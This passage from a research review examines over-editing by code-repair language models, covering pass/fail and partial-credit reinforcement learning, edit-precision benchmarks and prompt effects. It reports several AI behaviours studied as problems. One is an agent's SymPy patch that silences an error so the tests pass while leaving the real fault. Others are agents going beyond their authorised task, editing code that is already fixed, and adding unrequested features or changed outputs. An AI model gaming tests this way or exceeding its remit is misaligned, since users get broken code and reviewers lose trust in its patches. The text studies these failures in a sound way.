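Ke and colleagues approximate R as 1 minus the edit cost. With four guesses per step, the small fix to closest_integer would yield about 3.9 tokens per step and the rewrite about 1.1.

The measured differences are smaller. Ke and colleagues compared a model before training, after GRPO with a pass/fail reward, and after EA-GRPO, their variant that penalizes edit size. On Verilog, EA-GRPO raised the speed from 24.3 to 28.2 tokens per second (about 15%), while plain GRPO lowered it to 15.9 (about 35%). On Python, EA-GRPO raised the speed by 6% and plain GRPO lowered it by 5%.

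These figures measure tokens per second, but users care about total time. A rewrite much shorter than the original, like the one of closest_integer, could finish sooner despite the slower rate. The benefit also depends on the model returning the whole program rather than just a patch.

### When a small patch is the wrong one

Some bugs need a large change. If a program stores data in a form that can't represent a case it has to handle, a developer can add a special condition for each failure that users report, or change the representation once. Changing the representation takes a bigger diff but is often the better repair. The benchmarks described above contain no such bugs, so they don't test whether a model that has learned to make small edits would still redesign a program when it should.

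A small patch can also hide a fault. Wang and colleagues describe a bug in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. With automatic evaluation switched off, creating an ordinary point failed with an error message about imaginary coordinates. This happened because the function for extracting the imaginary part returned an unevaluated expression, which Python treated as true even when the imaginary part was zero. The developers changed one line to test explicitly for zero. An agent instead made the check for imaginary coordinates run only when evaluation was on. The error disappeared and the tests passed, but users could now create invalid points with imaginary coordinates.

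The agent's patch was only slightly larger than the developers' fix, so a reviewer would have had little reason to suspect it from its size. Results from early repair systems also suggest that small size is weak evidence of correctness. Many of these systems used patch size as one of their search criteria, as *Precise Debugging Benchmark* notes, but most of the plausible patches that Qi and colleagues examined were wrong.

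This matters for training as well as evaluation. When a reward considers size only after a patch passes, it still favours a necessary redesign if the tests reject every superficial patch, because nothing smaller passes. But if the tests accept a patch that merely silences an error, that patch can receive a higher reward than a longer one that removes the cause.

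## What pass/fail training does to a model's edits

Three of the 2026 studies used a pass/fail reward to train models to repair code and measured the models' edits. Ke and colleagues found much more over-editing after training than before. Zhan and colleagues found somewhat more by one measure, but slightly less by another for two of their three models. Zhu and colleagues give no direct comparison, but judging by their figures, little seems to have changed.

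### Python and Verilog repairs

Ke and colleagues trained the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight code model, to repair either Python or Verilog. The edit cost rose with the pass rate during training and eventually exceeded 0.6, which means changing more than six lines of a ten-line program.

They then tested the models on HumanEvalFix and on 352 Verilog programs with planted bugs. Dividing fix_1@1 by the pass rate gives the share of passing repairs that changed no more lines than the reference patch, which is the last column here:

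| Model and language | Pass rate | fix_1@1 | Passing repairs no larger than the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, Python | 53.8% → 80.5% | 33.7% → 34.3% | 63% → 43% |
| 7B, Python | 86.3% → 89.8% | 60.7% → 47.4% | 70% → 53% |
| 3B, Verilog | 45.9% → 47.9% | 34.1% → 18.6% | 74% → 39% |
| 7B, Verilog | 57.4% → 68.4% | 36.7% → 8.5% | 64% → 12% |

The 7B model changed most on Verilog, where its pass rate rose by 11 points but its small repairs fell by 28 points. Besides adding large repairs of programs the model used to get wrong, training eliminated most of the small repairs the model used to make.

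On single attempts, the 3B model on Python looks like an exception, because its fix_1@1 hardly moved while its pass rate rose by 27 points. With ten attempts per program, however, the chance that at least one produced a small repair fell from 61% before training to 42% afterwards. The chance that at least one passed barely changed, going from 86% to 88%. These results suggest that the trained model makes small repairs to fewer programs, but makes them more consistently. We would expect this narrowing if training reinforces whichever route already works best on each program.

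Some edits that are large by line count look more like small changes scattered over several lines than like new programs. Ke and colleagues measured the 7B model's passing repairs on Verilog in both tokens and lines. After pass/fail training, the share no larger than the reference fell from 76% to 24% in tokens. The share within twice the reference's size fell from 87% to 56% in tokens and from 85% to 35% in lines. At least a fifth of the trained model's passing repairs therefore changed more than twice as many lines as the reference but no more than twice as many tokens.

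All of these figures leave out failed repairs, but the speculative decoding tests cover every output and show the same trend. The tests used the buggy program's text as a guess at the model's output. On Verilog, 50% of guessed tokens were correct before training and 26% after. On Python, the rate fell from 58% to 48%.

Comparing a model's edits before and after training measures the effect of the whole training procedure, including the data and the prompt, not only the reward. But Ke and colleagues also trained models with the same data, number of steps and settings plus a penalty on large edits. Those models made more small repairs than the original models, so reinforcement learning on these programs does not have to make edits larger.

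### Lower precision without larger edits

Zhan and colleagues trained three newer models, Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.6-27B, on 5,274 Python programs with single-line bugs. On the training programs, the 4B model's average edit grew from 3.9 to 8.3 lines. The results on 1,205 programs held out from training are less clear:

| Model | Pass rate | Edit precision | Bug recall | Lines edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
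| 4B | 36.5% → 55.1% | 35.8% → 30.0% | 48.5% → 60.1% | 15.3 → 13.8 |
| 9B | 41.2% → 63.9% | 43.9% → 41.7% | 53.1% → 68.4% | 13.7 → 11.9 |
| 27B | 72.9% → 76.3% | 49.8% → 43.2% | 74.1% → 71.0% | 7.4 → 7.9 |

Precision fell at every model size, but the average edit also shrank slightly at 4B and 9B. Oddly, the 4B model's edits doubled in size on the training programs but shrank on the held-out programs, which come from the same benchmark. Even after doubling, the training edits averaged 8.3 lines, well below the held-out averages before and after training. The held-out set excludes programs that most models found easy, but those made up only about a quarter of the original pool, too few to account for the gap. Zhan and colleagues don't explain the gap, so it's safer not to compare edit sizes between the two sets.

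Passing edits may have grown even though the average edit size on held-out programs fell. The averages are per task, so they include failed attempts, which tend to be larger in these models. The published averages don't separate passing edits from failing ones, but suppose, for illustration, that the 4B model's failed edits average 20 lines and its passing edits average 7. With a pass rate of 36.5%, the overall average is about 15.3 lines. If training raises the pass rate to 55.1% and failed edits stay at 20 lines, the overall average drops to 13.8 even if passing edits grow to almost 9 lines.

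Precision has the opposite problem, because a bug that the model fails to repair adds nothing to it. A model that repairs more bugs should therefore score higher even if its edits are no tidier. At 4B and 9B, precision fell even though recall rose by 12 and 15 points respectively. Dividing precision by recall roughly estimates the share of an edit that was necessary when the model did repair something (it is exact if each program has one bug). This estimate fell from 74% to 50% at 4B, from 83% to 61% at 9B and from 67% to 61% at 27B.

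After training, the 27B model's recall is five points lower than its pass rate. This is also strange, because a program that passes has presumably had all its planted bugs repaired. Most likely, the model restructures some programs so heavily that the scorer can't match its edits to the bugs. Before training, its recall was slightly above its pass rate, so training may have made such restructuring more common.

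Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. In an appendix, Zhan and colleagues report a second pass/fail result for the 4B model, with a precision of 33.4% instead of 30.0%. Both are below the original model's 35.8%, but because two results for the same reward differ by 3.4 points, the 9B model's drop of 2.2 points is only weak evidence of a real effect.

### Causing over-editing or failing to cure it

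Zhan and colleagues call rewards based only on unit tests the root cause of over-editing. If that is right, training on such rewards should make a model over-edit more. This clearly happened to the models that Ke and colleagues trained, but Zhan and colleagues' own evidence is weaker. Before training, their 4B model already edited about 15 lines per program to repair single-line bugs, and afterward it edited about 14. The training barely reduced the over-editing and made the model's edits less precise.

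The original models may have picked up the habit from an earlier pass/fail reward. Developers commonly train models on unit test results before releasing them, so "before training" here means only before the repair training. Settling the question would require a model that had never been trained with a pass/fail reward.

The starting points may also explain part of the disagreement between the two studies. Before training, between 63% and 74% of the passing repairs by the Qwen2.5-Coder models were no larger than the reference, so these models already tended to make small repairs, a tendency that training could undo. Ke and colleagues asked only for a repair, whereas Zhan and colleagues asked for minimal edits during both training and testing, which might have limited how much the edits grew.

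After pass/fail training, the Qwen3.5 9B model quoted every buggy line in the reasoning it wrote before answering on 78% of the held-out programs, up from 43%. Some of those quotations may be incidental, because it also reasoned for longer and quoted more code in general. Still, together with the higher recall, they suggest that it became better at finding bugs. It seems to have located more errors but kept changing other lines too, which doesn't fit Ke and colleagues' explanation that their own models make large changes because they haven't located the error. Phrases such as "only fix" and "make minimal" were especially typical of the 9B model's reasoning, yet it still edited 12 lines on average. The 4B model improved much less at quoting the buggy lines, from 36% to 40%.

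Reinforcement learning can also make a model rewrite less. *BuggyMLE* (2026) compares the original Qwen3.5-9B with a version trained by reinforcement learning to repair multi-file machine learning projects. In one example, with ten bugs, the original model repeatedly rewrote the main script and never touched the modules that contained the defects. It bypassed one bug by accident and repaired none. In another, with five bugs, the trained model identified four suspicious pieces of code in different modules, reverted them together, and found the fifth when the validation score was no better than chance. These two examples were chosen to illustrate a change in behaviour, so they can't establish what a pass/fail reward does in general. They make sense if training favours whatever works, because a new main script can't repair a fault in another file that the project still uses.

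### A comparison without a matching baseline

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with several rewards, one of which depended only on correctness. They tested the resulting models on 400 programs with kinds of bugs that weren't in the training programs. The model trained on correctness alone passed 73.5% of the tasks, with an excess edit distance of 0.189 and an added cognitive complexity of 0.68.

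Zhu and colleagues don't report how the untrained model did on this test. On a different test, in which every program had exactly one bug, it had a pass rate of 74.5%, an excess of 0.089 and an added complexity of 0.43. The two tests aren't equally demanding, so pass/fail training may not have caused all of the apparent doubling in excess. When they repeated several other training methods for the one-bug test, the models' excess was much lower than on this test. It was 0.024 instead of 0.050 with their main reward, which penalises large edits, and 0.061 instead of 0.107 for a model trained to imitate its own smallest successful repairs.

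Another of their experiments gives a better idea of the missing baseline. They trained one version of the model with the edit penalty but let training adjust only a very small add-on to its weights. On the first test, this version passed 73.8% of tasks, with an excess of 0.166 and an added complexity of 0.68. If the penalty had any effect, it should have made the edits smaller, so the untrained model's excess on that test was probably at least 0.166. Pass/fail training therefore probably added at most about 0.02 to the excess, and possibly nothing. The pass rate probably didn't rise much either, which left little improvement for larger edits to explain and may be why the edits stayed about the same size.

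### Edits to programs without bugs

A model that rewrites code unnecessarily might also "repair" code that already works. Zhan and colleagues tested this by giving their models 1,512 correct programs. They recorded the no-op rate, which is how often the model returned the program unchanged, and the damage rate, which is how often its output failed the tests. Since the correct programs pass, damage can only come from a change. Dividing the damage rate by the share of programs that the model changed gives the last column:

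| Model | No-op rate | Damage rate | Changed programs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 30.6% → 19.3% | 19.3% → 17.8% | 28% → 22% |
| 9B | 36.6% → 30.7% | 18.7% → 11.4% | 29% → 16% |
| 27B | 31.1% → 26.9% | 15.5% → 12.6% | 22% → 17% |

After pass/fail training, all three models changed correct code more often but broke it less often. Most of the additional changes caused no test failures, though a reviewer would still have to read them. The 4B model's average edit to a correct program grew from 3.8 to 5.2 lines, while the 9B model's shrank from 3.8 to 2.6.

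During training, the 4B model's no-op rate on a separate set of 200 correct programs fell from 30.8% to an average of 20.5% over the last three checks.

Even the remaining no-ops may not reflect a judgement that the code was correct. The models could write up to 16,384 tokens of reasoning about each program, and the trained 9B model reached that limit on 91% of the programs. In those cases, it returned the code unchanged 34% of the time. When it finished reasoning before the limit, it left the code unchanged only 1% of the time, compared with 18% for the original model. For the 4B model, the same rate fell from 12% before training to 2% after. The no-op rates might therefore be quite different with another token limit.

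The models were partly following instructions. The test used the same prompt as training, which presents the program as buggy code and tells the model to fix the bugs, so returning a correct program unchanged contradicts the prompt. Returning a program unchanged also never earned a reward during training, because every training program contained a bug and always failed if left unchanged.

### Adding bug-free programs to the training set

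The training data may therefore have contributed to the problem as much as the reward did. On a correct program, a pass/fail reward gives 1 for returning the code unchanged and 0 for a change that breaks it. The original 4B model broke about 28% of the correct programs it changed, so leaving the code alone would have passed 100% of the time and changing it about 72%. The reward would then have favoured leaving correct code alone, just as it favours rewriting when rewrites pass more often. This effect would fade as the model's changes became harmless, because harmless changes also pass.

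Zhan and colleagues ran a similar experiment, though they did not test that reward on correct programs. They added 1,055 correct programs to the 5,274 buggy ones and still told the model in the prompt that there were bugs. They kept the pass/fail reward for the buggy programs. For the correct ones, they combined the test result with a penalty on the number of changed lines, so changing nothing earned the highest reward.

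The 4B model's no-op rate rose from 19.3% after ordinary pass/fail training to 73.7%, and its damage rate fell from 17.8% to 7.9%. The 9B model did about as well, with a no-op rate of 71.8% and the same 7.9% damage rate.

The added correct programs also changed how the models repaired buggy code, even though the reward for buggy code still ignored edit size. Compared with ordinary pass/fail training, the 4B model's average edit fell from 13.8 lines to 3.8 and its precision rose from 30% to 54%. At 9B, the average edit fell from 11.9 lines to 5.9 and precision rose from 42% to 55%. The models apparently learned to leave code alone in general, including the working parts of broken programs. But the experiment added the correct programs and a penalty together, so it can't show whether the correct programs alone would have been enough.

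The drawback was a lower pass rate on buggy programs, 50.6% instead of 55.1% at 4B and 61.3% instead of 63.9% at 9B. One possible reason is that the models sometimes returned a buggy program unchanged, but Zhan and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

Results from a related task suggest that training on correct programs need not make a model worse at noticing bugs. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained models to judge whether a program is buggy, and included correct programs so that the models wouldn't learn to call everything buggy. Fine-tuning raised the share of correct programs that Qwen2.5-Coder-3B recognised from 71% to 80%, and the share of buggy ones from 62% to 66%. This was supervised fine-tuning, and the model only had to recognise bugs, not repair them, so the same balance might be harder to reach with a pass/fail reward for repair.

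### A prompt that permits no change

A simpler remedy is to stop telling the model that the code is broken. Zhan and colleagues tried a prompt that asks the model to check for bugs first and to return the code exactly as given if there are none. It labels the program "Code" instead of "Buggy code". They applied it only at test time, without any further training. The no-op rates on the same 1,512 correct programs were:

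| Model | Usual prompt | Prompt that permits no change |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, original | 30.6% | 68.3% |
| 4B, pass/fail training | 19.3% | 51.4% |
| 9B, original | 36.6% | 71.0% |
| 9B, pass/fail training | 30.7% | 51.5% |
| 27B, original | 31.1% | 75.5% |
| 27B, pass/fail training | 26.9% | 67.9% |

Changing the prompt made far more difference than pass/fail training did. With the changed prompt, the original 4B and 9B models left correct code unchanged almost as often as the models trained on correct programs did with the usual prompt. Much of the unnecessary editing in the first test therefore happened because the models were falsely told there was a bug.

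But the new prompt also widened the gap between the original and trained models, from 11 points to 17 at 4B, from 6 to 20 at 9B, and from 4 to 8 at 27B. Training seems to have left the models with a tendency to treat programs as buggy, which the new instruction only partly overcomes. If training had only made them follow a prompt that says there are bugs more closely, the gap should have shrunk once the prompt stopped saying so. The trained models also lost their advantage of breaking correct programs less often. Under the new prompt, their rate was within one percentage point of the original models' rate at each size.

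Telling a model that it may leave code unchanged can make it too cautious. Zhan and colleagues report results for this prompt only on correct programs, but the idea comes from *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), which also tested code that still needed work. In that paper, a similar instruction reduced unnecessary edits to code that developers had already fixed, without lowering the success rate on code that nobody had touched. But when the code contained a partial fix, the agents often treated it as finished. All of these cases needed an edit, yet with the instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made one in only about 19% of them and GPT-5.4 mini in about 6%.

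## Rewriting in released models and the effect of instructions

In the training experiments, researchers chose the reward and could observe its effect on a model. With the larger models that companies release, outsiders can usually study only the edits. These edits vary widely, even between models that repair about the same number of programs.

### Precision and pass rates

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* has two test sets. PDB-Single contains 5,751 programs with one to four single-line bugs. PDB-Wild contains 484 programs with longer bugs, nearly half of them in files from real repositories. In October 2026, Zhan and colleagues reported results for newer models on 1,205 programs from PDB-Single. In all of these tests, the models were prompted to make minimal edits.

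| Model | Test set | Pass rate | Edit precision | Bug recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex (2025) | PDB-Single | 76.1% | 39.7% | 71.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | PDB-Single | 75.7% | 71.8% | 81.4% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex (2025) | PDB-Wild | 68.6% | 37.1% | 59.1% |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | PDB-Wild | 84.3% | 60.9% | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) | PDB-Wild | 75.8% | 77.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | PDB-Wild | 85.1% | 77.8% | 85.6% |
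| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | Part of PDB-Single | 82.0% | 53.5% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | Part of PDB-Single | 86.1% | 61.5% | 87.9% |

GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 pass equally often on PDB-Single, but about 60% of the lines that GPT-5.1-Codex edits are unnecessary, compared with 28% for Claude. OpenAI's later models are more precise, though GPT-5.5's precision on PDB-Wild is still 17 points below Claude Opus 4.7's. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest pass rate on PDB-Wild and ties for the highest precision, so a model can be precise without passing less often.

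Some of the tested models also wrote the bugs. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the ones in repository files, which might make them easier for it to undo. But GPT-5.1-Codex also contributed bugs and had the lowest precision on both sets, so any such advantage is probably small.

Zhu and colleagues tested models on their 400 programs with a default prompt that does not ask for small edits. The models that passed most often tended to edit least. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 passed at least 90% of the tasks with an excess edit distance below 0.08, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 passed between 71% and 77% with an excess between 0.33 and 0.44. The extra changes may have broken some repairs, or weaker debuggers may change more because they are less sure where the bug is.

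### Sixty lines for a one-line bug

In Zhu and colleagues' most striking example, a function has an off-by-one error that can be fixed by changing one line. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input validation, data type conversion, handling for missing values and code to resample curves. Both the one-line fix and GPT-5.4's version pass the task's five tests.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the specification doesn't require any of the added code. Five passing tests don't quite establish this, since a specification can require things its tests don't check. But other models' results show that passing didn't require so much code. The researchers gave the same function to 20 models, five times each, and among the models that passed every time, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60.

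To see what such additions consist of, they collected 530 passing repairs with an excess edit distance of at least 0.5, out of 8,195 passing repairs by five models. GPT-5.5 sorted them into types, and a repair could belong to more than one:

| Unnecessary change | Share of the 530 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broad checks or fallbacks | 64.2% | GPT-5.5 adds JSON parsing and several checks where one condition needed correcting |
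| Rewritten data flow | 63.2% | DeepSeek V3.2 replaces a simple count of fruit with its own dictionaries and loops |
| Different outputs or side effects | 34.7% | GPT-5.5 writes CPU readings as one JSON array instead of one record per line |
| New features | 23.6% | DeepSeek V3.2 adds a legend, a grid and extra lines to a plot |
| Backup data or resources | 3.2% | GPT-5.5 adds a hard-coded list of common words to ignore |

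The third type is the most worrying for anyone who relies on the existing code. A program that reads the CPU log line by line would stop working even though the repair passes its tests. Five models independently sorted a sample, and they agreed least on this type.

GPT-5.5 wrote 213 of the 530 repairs, so the shares partly reflect that model's style. When its repairs are excluded, the share with broad checks falls to 53% and the share with rewritten data flow rises to 70%. The 530 repairs are also the extreme cases, and about a third of all passing repairs were no larger than the reference.

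### Agents compared with developers

Results from whole repositories are more favourable to the models. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (November 2026), Goel, Steenhoek and Hu examined 6,728 successful patches for SWE-bench Verified, written by 18 models in GitHub's Copilot command-line agent. They divided each patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, undid one block at a time and reran the tests. They counted a block as unneeded if the tests still passed without it.

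The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as developers did, but 61% of the extra edits were tests and 13% were documentation, which many reviewers would welcome. In code alone, the median model changed 0.86 times as many lines as developers did. On average, 88.7% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were needed, compared with 86.4% in a developer's. Eleven models left less unneeded code than developers, and three, all versions of Gemini Flash, left more.

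The comparison depends on the test for whether a block is needed. Under a second check, which also counts a block as needed if it has the same effect on behaviour as the developers' patch, agents fall 4.5 points behind developers. That check favours developers because it uses their patch as the standard.

Undoing one block at a time can also miss a complete rewrite. If an agent replaces a whole function, the new version may form a single block, and the program fails when that block is undone. The measure then counts all of the rewrite as needed, even if a one-line fix would have worked. The line counts are therefore better evidence that agents don't usually rewrite large amounts of code in this setting.

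Agents wrote 83% of the unneeded blocks while making the fix and only about 4% while exploring or reproducing the problem, so most are not leftovers from debugging. Of the blocks that Goel and colleagues could test further, 89% changed what the program does, for example by raising an error on a nearby input.

Agents also did about as well as developers on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 longer tasks, mostly new features (not the agent of the same name described earlier). On average, 79.7% of an agent's code blocks were needed, compared with 78.5% of a developer's. But code made up 58% of the extra edits, so tests and documentation explain less of the additional size here.

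### Asking for a smaller edit

The default request in Zhu and colleagues' experiments ends with "Fix and complete my function." A model could reasonably take "complete" as permission to add to the function. The alternative request keeps those words and adds "but keep as much of the original code as possible."

Across 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting, adding the instruction cut the mean excess edit distance from 0.195 to 0.131. The pass rate rose in 40 of the 50, and the average gain was the 2.3 points mentioned earlier. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.5's excess fell from 0.299 to 0.159, still about twice that of Claude Opus 4.7 without the instruction.

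The wording of the instruction also matters. With Qwen3-14B, the same addition lowered the excess from 0.123 to 0.074. Asking for the smallest possible patch lowered it to 0.035, and a limit of three edited lines lowered it to 0.024. The model passed slightly more tasks with each of these prompts than with the default prompt.

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* tested the opposite change by removing its usual request for minimal edits. Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision fell by 40 percentage points, GPT-5.1-Codex's fell below 20%, and even Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell below 60%. The precision figures in the first table therefore show how models behave when asked for minimal edits, not how they behave by default. The comparison also shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro could make precise repairs but often didn't unless the prompt asked for them.

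A request for small edits can cost correct repairs. Ke and colleagues added one to their prompt for two older commercial models, with opposite results on Verilog:

| Model | Pass rate on Verilog | Passing repairs no larger than the reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69.5% → 56.0% | 3% → 40% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56.7% → 68.0% | 34% → 62% |

Without the request, GPT-4 almost never made a small repair. Its loss of 13.5 points would make sense if rewriting worked better for it than fixing in place. With ten attempts per program, the loss shrank to about five points, so GPT-4 could still repair most of these programs but did so less consistently. On Python, the same request slightly raised both models' pass rates.

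Instructions may help less in a large repository. Goel and colleagues cite work by Luo and colleagues in which asking for minimal patches barely helped. They also asked agents to check their own finished patches. The agents found only 36% of the unneeded code, and about a third of what they flagged was needed.

Telling an agent what it is allowed to do can also prevent actions more drastic than writing long diffs, such as deleting unrelated files. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) compared prompts with and without a statement of what the user had authorised. Removing the statement raised the share of runs in which Claude Code went beyond the task from 0% to 17.1%.

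### More reasoning, larger models and test feedback

Reasoning before answering helps models pass more tasks, but it doesn't reliably make their edits smaller. On PDB-Single, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 passed 79.0% of tasks, compared with 71.4% for the ordinary version, but its precision was lower, at 45.0% compared with 48.4%. The reasoning version of Kimi K2 also had a higher pass rate than the ordinary version, by nine points, and lower precision, by five points.

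In Zhu and colleagues' tests with the default prompt, reasoning slightly reduced excess rewriting for most models, though not for Claude Opus 4.7. When the prompt asked models to preserve the code, reasoning made Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 more faithful to the original but made DeepSeek V3.2 less faithful.

Larger models don't consistently edit less either. Within the Qwen2.5-Coder family, pass rates generally rose with size, but excess edit distance increased from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion. Zhan and colleagues' untrained Qwen models became more precise with size, although the largest belongs to a later generation.

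*Precise Debugging Benchmark* tested whether seeing test results helps models narrow down the fault, using 500 programs. In one version, models could revise a failed repair up to three times without seeing the tests. In another, they had up to three attempts and also saw the tests and error messages. Both versions raised pass rates and bug recall, but precision usually stayed the same or fell, and it was often lower when models could see the tests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had the highest precision of the systems with test feedback, at about 50%.

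The benchmark's explanation is that models treat a failed test as a reason for another broad rewrite. Failed attempts may also leave unnecessary changes behind, since a model revising its previous output has to remove them deliberately. In either case, the model can stop once the tests pass, and nothing prompts it to clean up the edit.

### Issues that are already fixed

A coding agent will sometimes receive a report of a bug that someone has already fixed. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, from May 2026, simulates this by applying the developers' fix in each of 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks before giving an agent the original report. The right response is to leave the code alone, though the agent may add tests or documentation. Across five models, agents changed the code in 35% to 65% of cases.

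The study then varied the instructions for two of the models. The figures are the share of tasks on which the agent correctly left the code alone:

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or make no change | 80.5% | 88.5% |

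Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised about equally often under the last two instructions that the bug was gone, in 79.5% and 81.0% of runs. It often edited the code anyway unless the prompt said it could stop. Some of these edits addressed a similar problem that the report hadn't mentioned, and others had no effect on the program's behaviour. Raising GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning effort from low to extra high made no significant difference.

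The study calls this an action bias, but its other results don't quite fit that name. Agents given only the bug report also failed to act on most code with an incorrect or partial fix. Claude Sonnet 4.6 edited 29% of those cases and 35% of the cases that were already fixed. For GPT-5.4 mini, the figures were about 23% and 40%. The incomplete fixes came from harder tasks, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. Still, agents that could tell finished code from unfinished code should have edited the unfinished code far more often. They may have relied too much on signs that somebody had already worked on the problem. Agents that correctly left fixed code alone had checked the project's history twice as often as those that edited it.

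Released models also edited bug-free programs in a test by Zhan and colleagues. With the usual prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol returned 48% of the programs unchanged, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next returned only 22% unchanged. Allowing Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to make no change raised its share to 49%.

### Tracing the differences to training

*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* suggests that reinforcement learning is the likely cause of the unnecessary edits, because nearly all the training tasks require a change. This explanation is plausible and fits what happened to Zhan and colleagues' smaller models, but the paper doesn't test it by training any models.

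Outsiders can't test it for most released models either, because companies rarely publish the full set of rewards they used. Zhan and colleagues write that leading laboratories commonly report using unit test results as the only reward when training code models, but those reports don't cover everything else that shaped a particular product. GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 may differ in their training data, their size and how their developers taught them to interpret requests, and any of these could contribute to the 32-point gap in precision. If both companies relied on pass/fail rewards, the gap would have to come from something other than the type of reward.

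## Rewards built from more detailed test results

A test run shows whether the code compiled, where it crashed and which tests it failed. A pass/fail reward discards these details. Several groups have tried to use them, mainly so that the model can learn from tasks on which no rollout passes. They usually aimed to raise the pass rate, not to make edits smaller.

### The share of tests passed

The simplest of these rewards is the share of tests that the program passes:

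```
R = tests passed / total tests
```

Suppose that five tests call closest_integer with 10, 14.5, −15.5, 15.3 and 0. The buggy version gets both halves wrong, so it would earn 0.6 if the model returned it unchanged. The rewrite that fails on negative halves earns 0.8, and the two-line fix earns 1. Now suppose a GRPO group contains one such fix, three such rewrites and four unchanged copies:

| Output | Share of tests passed | Advantage with partial credit | Advantage with pass/fail |
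|---|---|---|---|
| 1 two-line fix | 1.0 | +1.98 | +2.65 |
| 3 failing rewrites | 0.8 | +0.54 | −0.38 |
| 4 unchanged copies | 0.6 | −0.90 | −0.38 |

Partial credit reinforces the failing rewrites, which a pass/fail reward discourages. If the group had contained only four of these rewrites and four copies, a pass/fail reward would have had no effect because all eight would have failed. Partial credit would have given each rewrite an advantage of +1 and each copy −1. The rewrites pass only one more test than the copies, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are the same as if the rewrites had passed every test and the copies had passed none.

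A patch that passes only the easy tests gets a positive advantage whenever it passes more tests than its group's average. This is most likely on hard tasks, where few rollouts pass every test and where partial credit is supposed to help. The share of tests passed is also a poor guide to how many bugs remain, since one bug can cause nine tests to fail and another only one. Rewarding each repaired bug would avoid that problem, but it requires knowing where the bugs are.

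Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compared the two rewards while keeping everything else the same. Their models wrote programs from scratch, with 16 rollouts per problem and 768 training steps. They used GRPO and RLOO, a similar algorithm that compares each rollout with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table gives the chance that a single attempt passes, and the chance that at least one of 16 does:

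| Model and algorithm | One attempt: pass/fail → share of tests | 16 attempts: pass/fail → share of tests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% → 40.9% | 57.6% → 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% → 40.8% | 58.8% → 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% → 44.2% | 59.1% → 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% → 22.8% | 30.5% → 28.8% |

Partial credit made almost no difference to single-attempt results, except for Qwen3-4B, which did worse with it. With 16 attempts, results were slightly worse with partial credit in every comparison. Partial credit sped up early training for the DeepSeek model with GRPO, but the advantage faded.

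The share of tests passed did add information. In groups where rewards differed, 47% of the DeepSeek model's rollouts passed some tests but not all. But Li, Liu and colleagues argue that this share is an unreliable measure of how close a program is to being correct. A program with one small mistake can fail most tests, and a brute-force shortcut can pass many without leading towards a correct solution. When no rollout in a group passes everything, the updates from partial successes point in different directions and largely cancel out.

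Giving harder tests more weight didn't help, and neither did switching to a pass/fail reward after the first third of training. Models trained in these ways passed 40.4% and 40.6% of the time on single attempts, about the same as models trained only with pass/fail rewards. Results for code repair could differ because the model starts from a program that already passes some of the tests.

*RefineRL* (2026), a method for competitive programming, reduces the credit for easy tests in another way. It counts the tests passed before the first failure, k, and squares their share of the total, n:

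```
R = (k / n)²
```

With the five tests in the order above, an unchanged copy of closest_integer would earn 0.04 and the failing rewrite would earn 0.16. In the first group, the rewrites' advantage would fall from +0.54 to −0.15. In the group with no correct fix, squaring would not change the advantages under GRPO, because they are always +1 and −1 when four attempts earn one reward and the other four earn a different one. The reward also depends on the order of the tests, so an attempt that fails the first test earns nothing.

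An earlier method for training models to debug their own code combined partial test credit with a measure of similarity. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LEDEX*, rewarded a correction with

```
R = 5 × (similarity + share of tests passed) − 5
```

where similarity is the average CodeBLEU score against known correct versions. A correction that passes 60% of the tests and has a similarity of 0.8 earns +2, on a scale from −5 to +5, despite being wrong. Compared with supervised training alone, reinforcement learning changed the overall pass rate by between −0.6 and +3.5 percentage points, depending on the model and benchmark. That training also rewarded the model's explanations of the bugs, so the gains don't isolate the effect of partial test credit.

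### Credit for compiling and running

A program can earn partial credit without passing any tests. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives 0.2 for Python that parses, 0.4 if it also runs without an error, and 0.6 if it prints anything. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests passed. This scheme distinguishes between failures that a pass/fail reward scores the same, but it gives 0.6 to a program that prints a random word. In repair, most buggy programs already parse and run, so outputs that fix nothing would still earn much of this reward.

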